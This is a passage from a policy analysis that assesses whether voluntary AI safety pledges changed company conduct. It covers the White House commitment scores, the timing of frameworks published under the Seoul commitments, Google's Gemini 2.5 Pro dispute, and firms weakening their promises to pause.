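The average is 52 percent in the online version of the study. The conference version, by Wang and colleagues, gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its main text. The main-text figure represents 256 passes, five more than in the online version. Two of the extra passes are for sharing information with other companies, and the other three appear to be Palantir's for protecting model weights. In the detailed scores, Palantir passes all three weight-security indicators by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models.

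Those three passes also explain why the study puts the average for weight security at 17 percent (8 passes out of 48) in some places and 22.9 percent (11 out of 48) in another. Both versions list Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero on this promise, which contradicts the higher figure. If the promise doesn't apply to Palantir, the simplest solution is to leave the company out, which gives 8 out of 45, or 18 percent.

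### How the scoring rules affected the results

The same kind of default explains much of the 92 percent for watermarking. In the conference version, eight of the 16 companies had no models that produce audio or images, so they automatically passed all four watermarking indicators. Apple had such models and failed all four. Without those models, its total score would have doubled from four passes to eight. Excluding the watermarking indicators lowers the average for all companies from 53 to 47 percent.

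Every company also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The consortium started in early 2024 with more than 200 members, so most of them had not signed the pledge. Palantir and Scale AI each had a published score of 37 percent, based on 11 passes, five of which came from the consortium and the watermarking defaults.

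Other rules lowered scores. The fourth promise lets a company either set up a new reward scheme for people who find flaws in its models or add its AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks for a promise it had arguably kept in full. Five companies got half marks and three got full marks. If either route had been enough for full marks, the average for this promise would have been 50 percent instead of 34.

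Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a first-anniversary review of the pledge, shows that assessments also depend heavily on what counts as a reward scheme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that even a scheme that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had full marks on this promise from Wang and colleagues.

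The rule with the widest effect is that a company fails an indicator if it doesn't disclose enough to show that it met it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but failed the red-teaming indicator because its documents didn't show that the exercises had covered misuse, risks to society and national security. It also sells software for detecting insider threats, but it failed the indicator on insider threats because it didn't say whether it protected its own AI systems this way. These decisions are reasonable under the study's rules, but they don't show that Salesforce neglected either task.

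### What disclosure can stand in for

Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, is mainly about publishing things, so a company's publications are direct evidence of whether it kept that promise. For most of the others, disclosure stands in for conduct. If published claims are true, the pass rate on an indicator is

pass rate = share of companies that do it × share of those that publish adequate evidence

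Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to pass the indicator on insider threats. The scores would be the same whether only Anthropic had a programme or all 16 had one and only Anthropic described its own.

A company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company passed each of the three weight-security indicators, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger. That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but the 17 percent still doesn't measure how well they protect their models.

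The opposite error is also possible, because a company can pass based on a favourable document despite contrary evidence. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues mention this conflict and explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps.

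News reports could have exposed more such conflicts. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, before knowing whether it was safe to launch. OpenAI reportedly rushed the internal tests through in a week. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming a later model, o1, but their rules would have excluded the article anyway. A score based on disclosure is therefore probably too low for companies that do good work without disclosing it and too high for those that publish good policies but apply them badly.

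### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same initial answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 percent. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, since two people who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each scorer said yes about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.756 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.51. That rate is an assumption, but it is close to the 53 percent of final scores that were passes. If both scorers had said yes 70 percent of the time, kappa would be about 0.42.

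Wang and colleagues call the raw figure "substantial agreement", but a kappa of 0.51 is only "moderate" on the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Some of the agreement was probably also easy, because 48 of the scores were automatic passes for watermarking and the consortium. If the scorers agreed on all 48, they agreed on 73 percent of the rest.

The scorers disagreed on 117 scores, an average of about seven per company, so discussion among the authors settled nearly a quarter of a typical company's score. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means very little. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to result from scorers reading documents differently. Averages for groups of companies are also fairly reliable, unless the scorers tended to resolve doubts in favour of one group.

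Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements partly on the pledge's ambiguous wording, along with differences in how much detail companies publish. Two people who had studied the text closely often couldn't agree on whether a company had kept a promise, so the companies may not have known exactly what they were promising.

### Why the first signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent. The eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent in the conference version and 42.5 percent in the online one. If the pledge changes behaviour gradually, the July group might be ahead because it had longer to act.

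The difference in time is too small to explain much of the gap. The July signers had about 17 months before the cut-off, and the September signers had more than 15. A very generous estimate of the pledge's effect would assume that every company started at zero and gained points steadily from the day it signed. The July group would then have gained about 4 percentage points a month, so its extra seven and a half weeks would account for about 7 points of the 24-point gap.

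Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the July signers' businesses already fitted the promises better. The scores support this. Inflection signed in July but got only 37 percent, the same as four of the September signers. The other six July signers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent. Membership itself helped them pass two information-sharing indicators, but leaving those out narrows the 34-point gap between members and non-members by only about 3 points.

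The pledge also suited these companies better. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies that later scored highest. A promise to guard the weights of powerful unreleased models is much more relevant to them than to a company that mostly builds products on other people's models. Large companies also have more staff to write the reports that earn points, whether or not they behave more safely.

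The pledge may still have had an effect, perhaps a stronger one on the July signers because reporters and officials watched them more closely. But that explanation and the one about business fit both predict higher scores for the leading developers, and scores from a single date can't distinguish between them.

Apple's low score could mean that companies need time to act on the commitments, since it had only five months between signing and the cut-off, but it could also reflect Apple's recent entry into the market. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's signature was "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had announced in June. On that account, the decision to sell AI products led Apple to sign, and would also have led it to start testing and documenting its models.

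### What an estimate of the effect would need

The most important missing figure is the same companies' score before July 2023. It would not have been zero, because some passes were based on earlier work and so can't be effects of the pledge. Scale AI passed the indicator on reporting inappropriate uses with a policy from 2022. Salesforce passed the one on protecting children because of its role in a task force, for which the source is a 2019 announcement. Adobe got full marks for watermarking, but it had helped to found the main industry standard for labelling digital content in 2021.

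An indicator can also measure more than a company promised. Salesforce signed the September text, which applied to models more powerful than the company's best at the time. But Salesforce passed the indicators for reporting capabilities and limitations because of a paper on XGen-7B, a model it had released before signing.

Researchers could still reconstruct much of the baseline from archived websites and dated documents. They should score companies as they stood in April 2023, before the May meeting at the White House, so that the baseline excludes changes made in anticipation of the commitments. Older web pages are more likely to be missing, which could make a company seem to have improved when it hadn't. To avoid this, researchers should count only the kinds of evidence that would probably have survived from both April 2023 and the later scoring date.

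They would also need scores for non-signers. AI21 Labs and Midjourney are candidates, although neither is much like Google. The September signers offer a closer comparison, but only for the seven weeks before they joined. That is very little time to change a security programme, and some of them were probably already talking to the White House. Apple did not sign until July 2024, a year after the first companies, but its own AI products arrived at almost the same time, so any later change in its score would be hard to attribute to the pledge.

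For a few actions, process tracing may be more useful than scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising to establish or join such a body. They can't have organised it in five days. Perhaps the talks with the White House led them to create it, or perhaps officials wrote the promise around a plan the companies already had. Early drafts of the pledge and the companies' emails about the forum would probably show whether the promise or the plan came first.

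### A questionnaire and a transparency index

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done about each promise. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied and Inflection did not. The replies contained more evidence of increased red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of increased information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, or public reporting. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the Benton Institute's summary of the magazine's article, says it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how companies handled their own products but thought they were far from good governance.

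Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's. This agreement offers only limited support, because both rely on what companies choose to disclose about themselves. Companies can also judge their own compliance generously. For example, Meta claimed to have kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit on that promise for information that was already public.

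Unlike a search of company websites, a questionnaire can cover unpublished information. The most useful questions would be when each practice began, who approved it and whether the company had budgeted for it before hearing of the pledge. Companies would have reason to overstate the pledge's influence or make themselves look good, so they would need to support their answers with documents.

Neither of these sources shows change over time, but repeated scoring could. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The first edition appeared in October 2023, so it also lacks a baseline from before the pledge. The average score was 37 in that edition, 58 in 2024 and 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency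 Index* (2025).

These figures reflect changes in the index's method and in the companies it scored, as well as any changes in the companies' conduct. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which let companies disclose things they had never published. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The first edition had said that later ones would adjust the indicators as the technology and policy changed. This keeps the index relevant but makes an 18-point fall difficult to interpret. Scoring a few companies under both the old and new rules in each edition would show how much of a change in scores came from the rules.

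The rankings also differ from those of Wang and colleagues. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index finished in the middle, whereas the forum's six members took the top six places when scored on the White House pledge. The index covers subjects that the pledge hardly mentions, such as training data, so this difference may be further evidence that the pledge suited the leading developers. The index's researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, publishing scores may mostly lead the lowest-ranked companies to disclose more.

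The index could also support a comparison like the one between targeted and untargeted chemicals in 33/50. The pledge covers publishing safety evaluations but not revealing training data. If it changed what companies disclose, signers' openness about evaluations should have increased more than their openness about data, and that difference should be larger than it is for non-signers. The 2025 edition finds that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks. But customers want to know what a model can do, and copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say less about their data, so a gap among signers alone would be weak evidence that the pledge worked. Researchers would need the same indicators for both groups over several years, including at least one before the pledge.

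## The Seoul commitments: did the deadline bring out the safety frameworks?

Unlike the White House pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments set a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company published a document and roughly when.

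The text that the UK government released also specifies what a framework would have to contain. Companies would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately reduced, become intolerable, and explain how they plan to stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They would also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold some sensitive commercial information.

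The sponsors knew that some signers had already done the main thing they promised. According to a British government statement reported by Kuwait Times (2024), companies that had "not already shared" how they assess risks would publish their frameworks under the agreement.

### Who published, and when

The best record of the frameworks is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stake in the subject because it proposed such frameworks in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one. But the documents are public, so outsiders can easily check the list.

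The table combines that list with company announcements and the dates in some file names. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined after the Seoul summit.

| Signer | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | September 2023 | Before signing |
| OpenAI (US) | December 2023 | Before signing |
| Google (US) | 17 May 2024 | Four days before signing |
| Magic* (US) | Summer 2024 | Before signing |
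| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | Before the deadline |
| Meta (US) | Early February 2025 | Before the deadline |
| G42 (UAE) | Early February 2025 | Before the deadline |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | Probably before the deadline |
| Microsoft (US) | February 2025 | Probably before the deadline |
| Amazon (US) | About 9 or 10 February 2025 | At the deadline |
| xAI (US) | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August | Late |
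| Nvidia* (US) | By March 2025 | Probably late |
| IBM (US) | Summary of existing practices | None on METR's count |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Framework for AI on its devices | None on METR's count |
| Inflection AI (US) | – | None |
| Mistral AI (France) | – | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | – | None |
| Zhipu AI (China) | – | None |
| 01.AI* (China) | – | None |
| MiniMax* (China) | – | None |

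The entries for Cohere and Microsoft say "probably" because METR's list, which appears to run in order of publication, puts both before Amazon.

xAI is the hardest to classify. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that its February draft consisted largely of placeholders and that the more complete version came six months late. The copy of the draft that METR linked to carries the date 20 February, though xAI may have posted an earlier copy in time for the summit.

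By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signers have published a framework. The total has not changed since soon after the deadline. The March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* list the same 12 signers. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still counted eight signers that had failed to honour the commitment.

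### The most the pledge could have caused

Signing the Seoul commitments can't have caused a company to publish a framework it had already published, so the publication dates limit how much effect the pledge could have had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, had published one by the time METR first compared such policies in 2024. A copy of the Seoul text from September of that year did not yet list Magic as a signer.

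The remaining eight companies are Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The pledge therefore caused at most eight of the 20 signers (40 percent) to publish a first framework, compared with the headline figure of 60 percent. Sixteen signers had no framework when they signed, and half of them have since published one.

The true number is probably lower. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced its framework less than four weeks after signing and presented it as a more detailed successor to ethics principles from 2021 and a consultation process from 2022 (NAVER, 2024), so some of the work had probably begun before May.

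The ceiling also depends on what counts as a framework. It would rise to ten if it included the IBM and Samsung documents, which METR described in March 2025 as similar to the others and published "in response to" the Seoul commitments. The calculation covers only first publication. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework on 4 February, six days before the Paris summit, and the pledge may have influenced the changes or the release date.

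### Google's four-day lead

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its first safety framework on the Friday before the Seoul summit, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The framework predates the pledge, but Google may have published it in anticipation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with companies in the weeks before the summit. If so, Google would have known that it was about to promise a framework.

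Some details of the announcement fit this. DeepMind aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, the same time as the Paris deadline. A critique from the time, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, points out that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit", and that it doesn't yet tie safety measures to test results. A company might well publish a document in that state because a summit was four days away.

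DeepMind had reasons besides the Seoul summit to write a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and DeepMind had published research on testing for dangerous capabilities two months earlier. Its announcement, reposted as *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, says the framework builds on that kind of research and follows "Responsible Capability Scaling", a term from the British government's guidance for the Bletchley summit. Most likely, DeepMind was already working on a framework and the Seoul summit brought the announcement forward. If the summit instead caused DeepMind to write the framework, the maximum number of companies whose frameworks can be credited to the summit rises from eight to nine.

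### The rush before Paris

The best evidence that the pledge had an effect is the timing of the other frameworks. After the summer of 2024, no signer published a first framework for about six months. Then Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon apparently did so in about the ten days before the Paris summit. xAI and Nvidia followed within weeks, and after that METR's list gained no new names for the rest of the year.

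The companies were almost certainly working to the deadline. If the eight companies had published on random days between the Seoul summit and the end of 2025, an average of about 0.14 frameworks would have appeared in any given ten days, but five appeared in ten days near the deadline. Chance can't explain this, and neither can a general rise in concern about AI risk, which would not have peaked in one particular week.

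This shows that the deadline affected when companies published their frameworks, which is a weaker effect than changing whether they published at all. As with the AI safety institutes, companies could have held finished frameworks for the summit or rushed out ones they had planned for later in 2025.

The quality of the documents may help to separate these explanations. A company that wanted a framework for its own purposes would have little reason to publish one full of placeholders unless it also faced a deadline. xAI's draft is therefore better evidence that the pledge caused a publication than Microsoft's more complete framework is. The same reasoning applies to IBM's summary of its existing practices, which IBM seems to have published to have something to show.

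A company's statement that it published its framework because of the Seoul commitments is less useful, since the company has a strong incentive to present a framework it had already planned as fulfilling its promise. An internal staffing request that mentions the Paris deadline would be much stronger evidence.

### Early movers, absentees and coming law

Two leading developers published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul pledge. Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft might eventually have done the same without it, because customers, staff and regulators could have asked why they had no equivalent.

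The eight signers without a framework on METR's list show how weak the pledge was on its own. They missed a public deadline, and most of them still hadn't published a framework at the end of 2025, ten months later. The pledge may still have influenced the other signers. But if companies complied to protect their reputations, that motive wasn't enough even for Mistral, the best-known AI developer in Europe. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked Mistral last.

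The main rival explanation for the frameworks is coming regulation, and here the dates are informative:

- **European Union.** The AI Act became law in mid-2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a month after the EU issued a code of practice that asks companies for a safety framework.
- **California.** The governor vetoed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. A lighter one, S.B. 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.
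- **New York.** The governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws required a safety framework by February 2025. Pressure from California had, if anything, eased after the veto, five months before the rush to publish. S.B. 53 can't explain the rush either, because it became law seven months after the Paris summit. The EU's Act is a more plausible explanation, since companies knew by 2024 that its duties were coming. It could explain why they were willing to write frameworks, but not why so many published them in the same week.

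Mistral's absence also counts a little against the European explanation, since a French company has at least as much reason as an American one to prepare for EU law. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that sign the code have to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company could do that without appearing on METR's list of public documents.

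The law matters more in explaining what happened later. xAI published its fuller framework in the same month that the EU's duties began to apply, so it is poor evidence that the Seoul pledge had a delayed effect. From January 2026, California would have required the largest developers to publish a framework even without the Seoul summit. For a company like Amazon or Meta, the pledge may have brought publication forward by less than a year. Any effect could last longer for smaller signers that these laws don't cover.

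A count of frameworks from 2026 onwards would also mix documents that companies wrote for different reasons. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with S.B. 53 and kept its voluntary policy.

Legislators may have been responding to the pledge. Zhang and colleagues say that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. If the Seoul commitments helped make frameworks standard practice, treating the law only as a rival explanation understates the pledge's effect. But Anthropic started the practice with its 2023 policy, before the summit, so it's hard to say how much the summit contributed.

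### Companies that did not sign

All 12 companies that METR lists signed the Seoul commitments. Signers went from three frameworks to 12 while non-signers stayed at zero, so a simple difference-in-differences estimates an effect of nine of the 20 signers, or 45 percentage points. This is above the ceiling of 40 because it counts Magic's framework as an effect of the pledge, even though the framework came before Magic signed. Magic's case also suggests that companies with a framework can sign without extra work, so some of the overlap between signing and publishing may come from publishers deciding to sign.

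The 16 companies that had joined the White House pledge make a somewhat better comparison, because all of them had been willing to make one public promise about AI. Ten of them also signed the Seoul commitments, and seven of those ten had no framework at the time. Five of the seven have since published one. The six that did not sign (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) have published none. But the Seoul text covers only models at the frontier of general ability, and most of these six do not build such models, so those companies would have had little reason to write a framework whether or not they had signed.

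Chinese companies are the most obvious non-signers that do build such models. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge organised by a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to test models before release and throughout their use, including with red-teaming, and to set up processes for managing risks.

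This looks like spillover. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar promises and sometimes identical language in the two texts, which he took as good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, where Zhipu was the only one of them to sign. So at least some companies in the comparison group had heard the request and later made a similar promise in the Chinese text.

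If the Chinese pledge led a company such as DeepSeek to test its models more thoroughly, comparing that company with Seoul signers would understate the effect of the Seoul commitments.

This problem is smaller for the publication of frameworks. The Chinese pledge put more emphasis on data security and open-source models, and Singer notes that it lacked the focus on "redlines" central to the Seoul text. None of the companies that signed only the Chinese pledge appears on METR's list, so there is no increase among them to subtract. A more likely example of such spillover came in July 2025, when the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. They offered it as a model for other developers.

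More seriously, the Chinese comparison mixes up the effect of signing with the effect of nationality. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) have published no frameworks either, so the estimated effect of signing within China is zero. Outside China, 12 of 17 signers have published frameworks. Comparing all signers with Chinese non-signers would mean crediting the pledge with whatever makes Western companies more likely to publish frameworks, including the laws they expect to face.

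Disclosure seems to be rare among Chinese developers. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the results. A comparison based on published documents would miss such tests, including any that either pledge had prompted.

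### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that lacked what the Seoul commitments called for. METR's December 2025 edition records which of nine common elements each framework includes. Three of these elements closely match the Seoul commitments: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development.

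Nine of the 12 frameworks have thresholds, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six have all three elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. If only frameworks with all three elements count, the pledge can have produced at most three new ones, or perhaps four if it led DeepMind to add the commitments that critics had found missing from its first version.

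Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, used a much more demanding standard. They adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. They scored all 12 frameworks on every criterion and gave a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score.

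Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would get 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall can't be due to the field being young. The gap between the median and this composite was largest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the composite 75 percent. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

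These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. Companies never promised in Seoul to match the nuclear industry, so a company could keep its promise in full and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues also scored the content of the frameworks, not what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement.

They found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but an outsider could not assess this for many of these thresholds.

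The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signers on their Seoul promises. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten had failed to fulfil every component in public. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group's director, Tyler Johnston, advised readers on LessWrong not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take".

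The trackers disagree about compliance mainly because they set different standards. METR lists frameworks from ten of the 16 original signers, while the Midas Project found that only six had done everything they promised. Meta isn't among those six, although its framework is one of six from original signers that have all three of the elements above. One reason to be strict with Meta is a clause that Johnston singled out, under which it would protect its models only as far as is "commercially practicable". He also objected to a passage in the second version of Google DeepMind's framework, under which the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. He doubted that policies with such clauses count as fulfilling a commitment.

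Neither tracker has a baseline, but researchers could easily create one by scoring the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as they stood in May 2024. They could then score the versions in force in February 2025 on the same criteria. If the pledge improved existing frameworks, the scores should have risen most on the subjects the Seoul text covers. Later versions would be less suitable. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

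A published framework is also a poor guide to a company's overall safety record. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three companies: xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework; Mistral, which had signed but published no framework; and DeepSeek, which had never signed.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerned Google, which had published its safety framework before the deadline. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety testing. A manager told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, its usual safety report, because the release was experimental.

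On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American AI institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published a model card a week later, 22 days after the release, but it did not mention outside testing. An update on 28 April referred to "third party external testers" without naming them, according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a campaign group that opposes the current pace of AI development.

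In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models undergo safety checks, "including by UK AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers". It also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

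One of the two breaches PauseAI alleged was that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first safety report came three weeks after the public got access to the model. This is hard to prove, because Google said it had tested the model internally before release. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for a report on each model.

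The stronger charge is that Google left the British institute's role unclear for five months, although a reporter had asked about it directly. Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. The phrase "if at all" suggests that a company should give an answer even if no government is involved. Google's best defence is that the text doesn't require a separate explanation for every model or set a deadline for one.

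The British government, which had co-sponsored the commitments, was less direct than the letter. When asked in July for the government's assessment of Google's compliance, technology minister Feryal Clark replied that it expected all signers "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

Even if Google broke a promise, the pledge may have influenced what it did. The parliamentarians could hold the company to a specific sentence in the Seoul text, and Google named the institute in its reply. If Google would otherwise have stayed silent, the pledge had a small effect on disclosure. But Google might have answered any complaint from 60 parliamentarians, even without the pledge.

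Google's 22-day delay on one release can't show whether signing made the company more open. A better measure would be the number of days between each major model's release and its first safety report, for every large developer, starting at least a year before the Seoul summit. If the pledge worked, signers' delays should have shortened after May 2024.

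## Withdrawn promises to pause: what revisions of safety frameworks show

A company can write a safety framework in a few weeks without slowing its business. Pausing costs far more, because the company has to leave an expensive model idle while its rivals sell theirs. Several companies promised in their frameworks to pause if a model became too dangerous for their existing safeguards. This promise had more depth, in the sense Downs and colleagues used, than almost anything else in the frameworks, because few companies would pause without it.

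The effect of a promise is easiest to see when keeping it requires a sacrifice. If a company holds back a profitable model for six months and cites its promise, few other explanations are plausible. Similarly, the best evidence that the IMF's Article VIII influences governments comes from those that keep allowing payments abroad when they are short of dollars.

Until a model reaches the danger threshold, a company's conduct doesn't show whether it would keep a promise to pause. Four leading companies loosened their promises in 2025 and 2026, apparently before any of them had paused a model to keep one. The main evidence is therefore how and why they rewrote the promises.

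### What four companies promised

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. The table draws on that study and the companies' own documents.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | February 2026: delay only if certain conditions about competitors hold |
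| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing any model that still poses a "critical" risk after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards aren't ready | September 2025: may take account of how much risk its model adds to that from competitors |
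| Meta | February 2025: "do not release" a high-risk model | 2026: "deploy with mitigations" |

These changes differ in size, and OpenAI kept a strict rule on paper. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that before using the new exception, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception still drew criticism at the time. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, so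 it is hard to say what the strictest part of the promise required.

Google DeepMind had never firmly promised to pause, because its 2024 text allowed other protective steps instead. Meta's change may be smaller than the two labels suggest. Its old framework also called for reducing a high-risk model's dangers to a moderate level, after which the company could presumably release the model. The new one allows release only with strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu found that the revision tightened some parts of this commitment and loosened others, and counted it as a weakening because the coding rules classify all mixed changes that way.

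### Anthropic's road to version 3.0

Anthropic made the clearest promise and gave the fullest explanation for withdrawing it. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. In the first version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety procedures for the level it had reached. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

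Anthropic had already softened this promise in version 2.0, in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures. It also widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then press the US government to regulate.

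Zhu found no mention of the softer pause wording in Anthropic's account of version 2.0. In its changelog, Anthropic described that version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. This was partly true, because elsewhere in the policy Anthropic still promised that if a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place.

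Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one:

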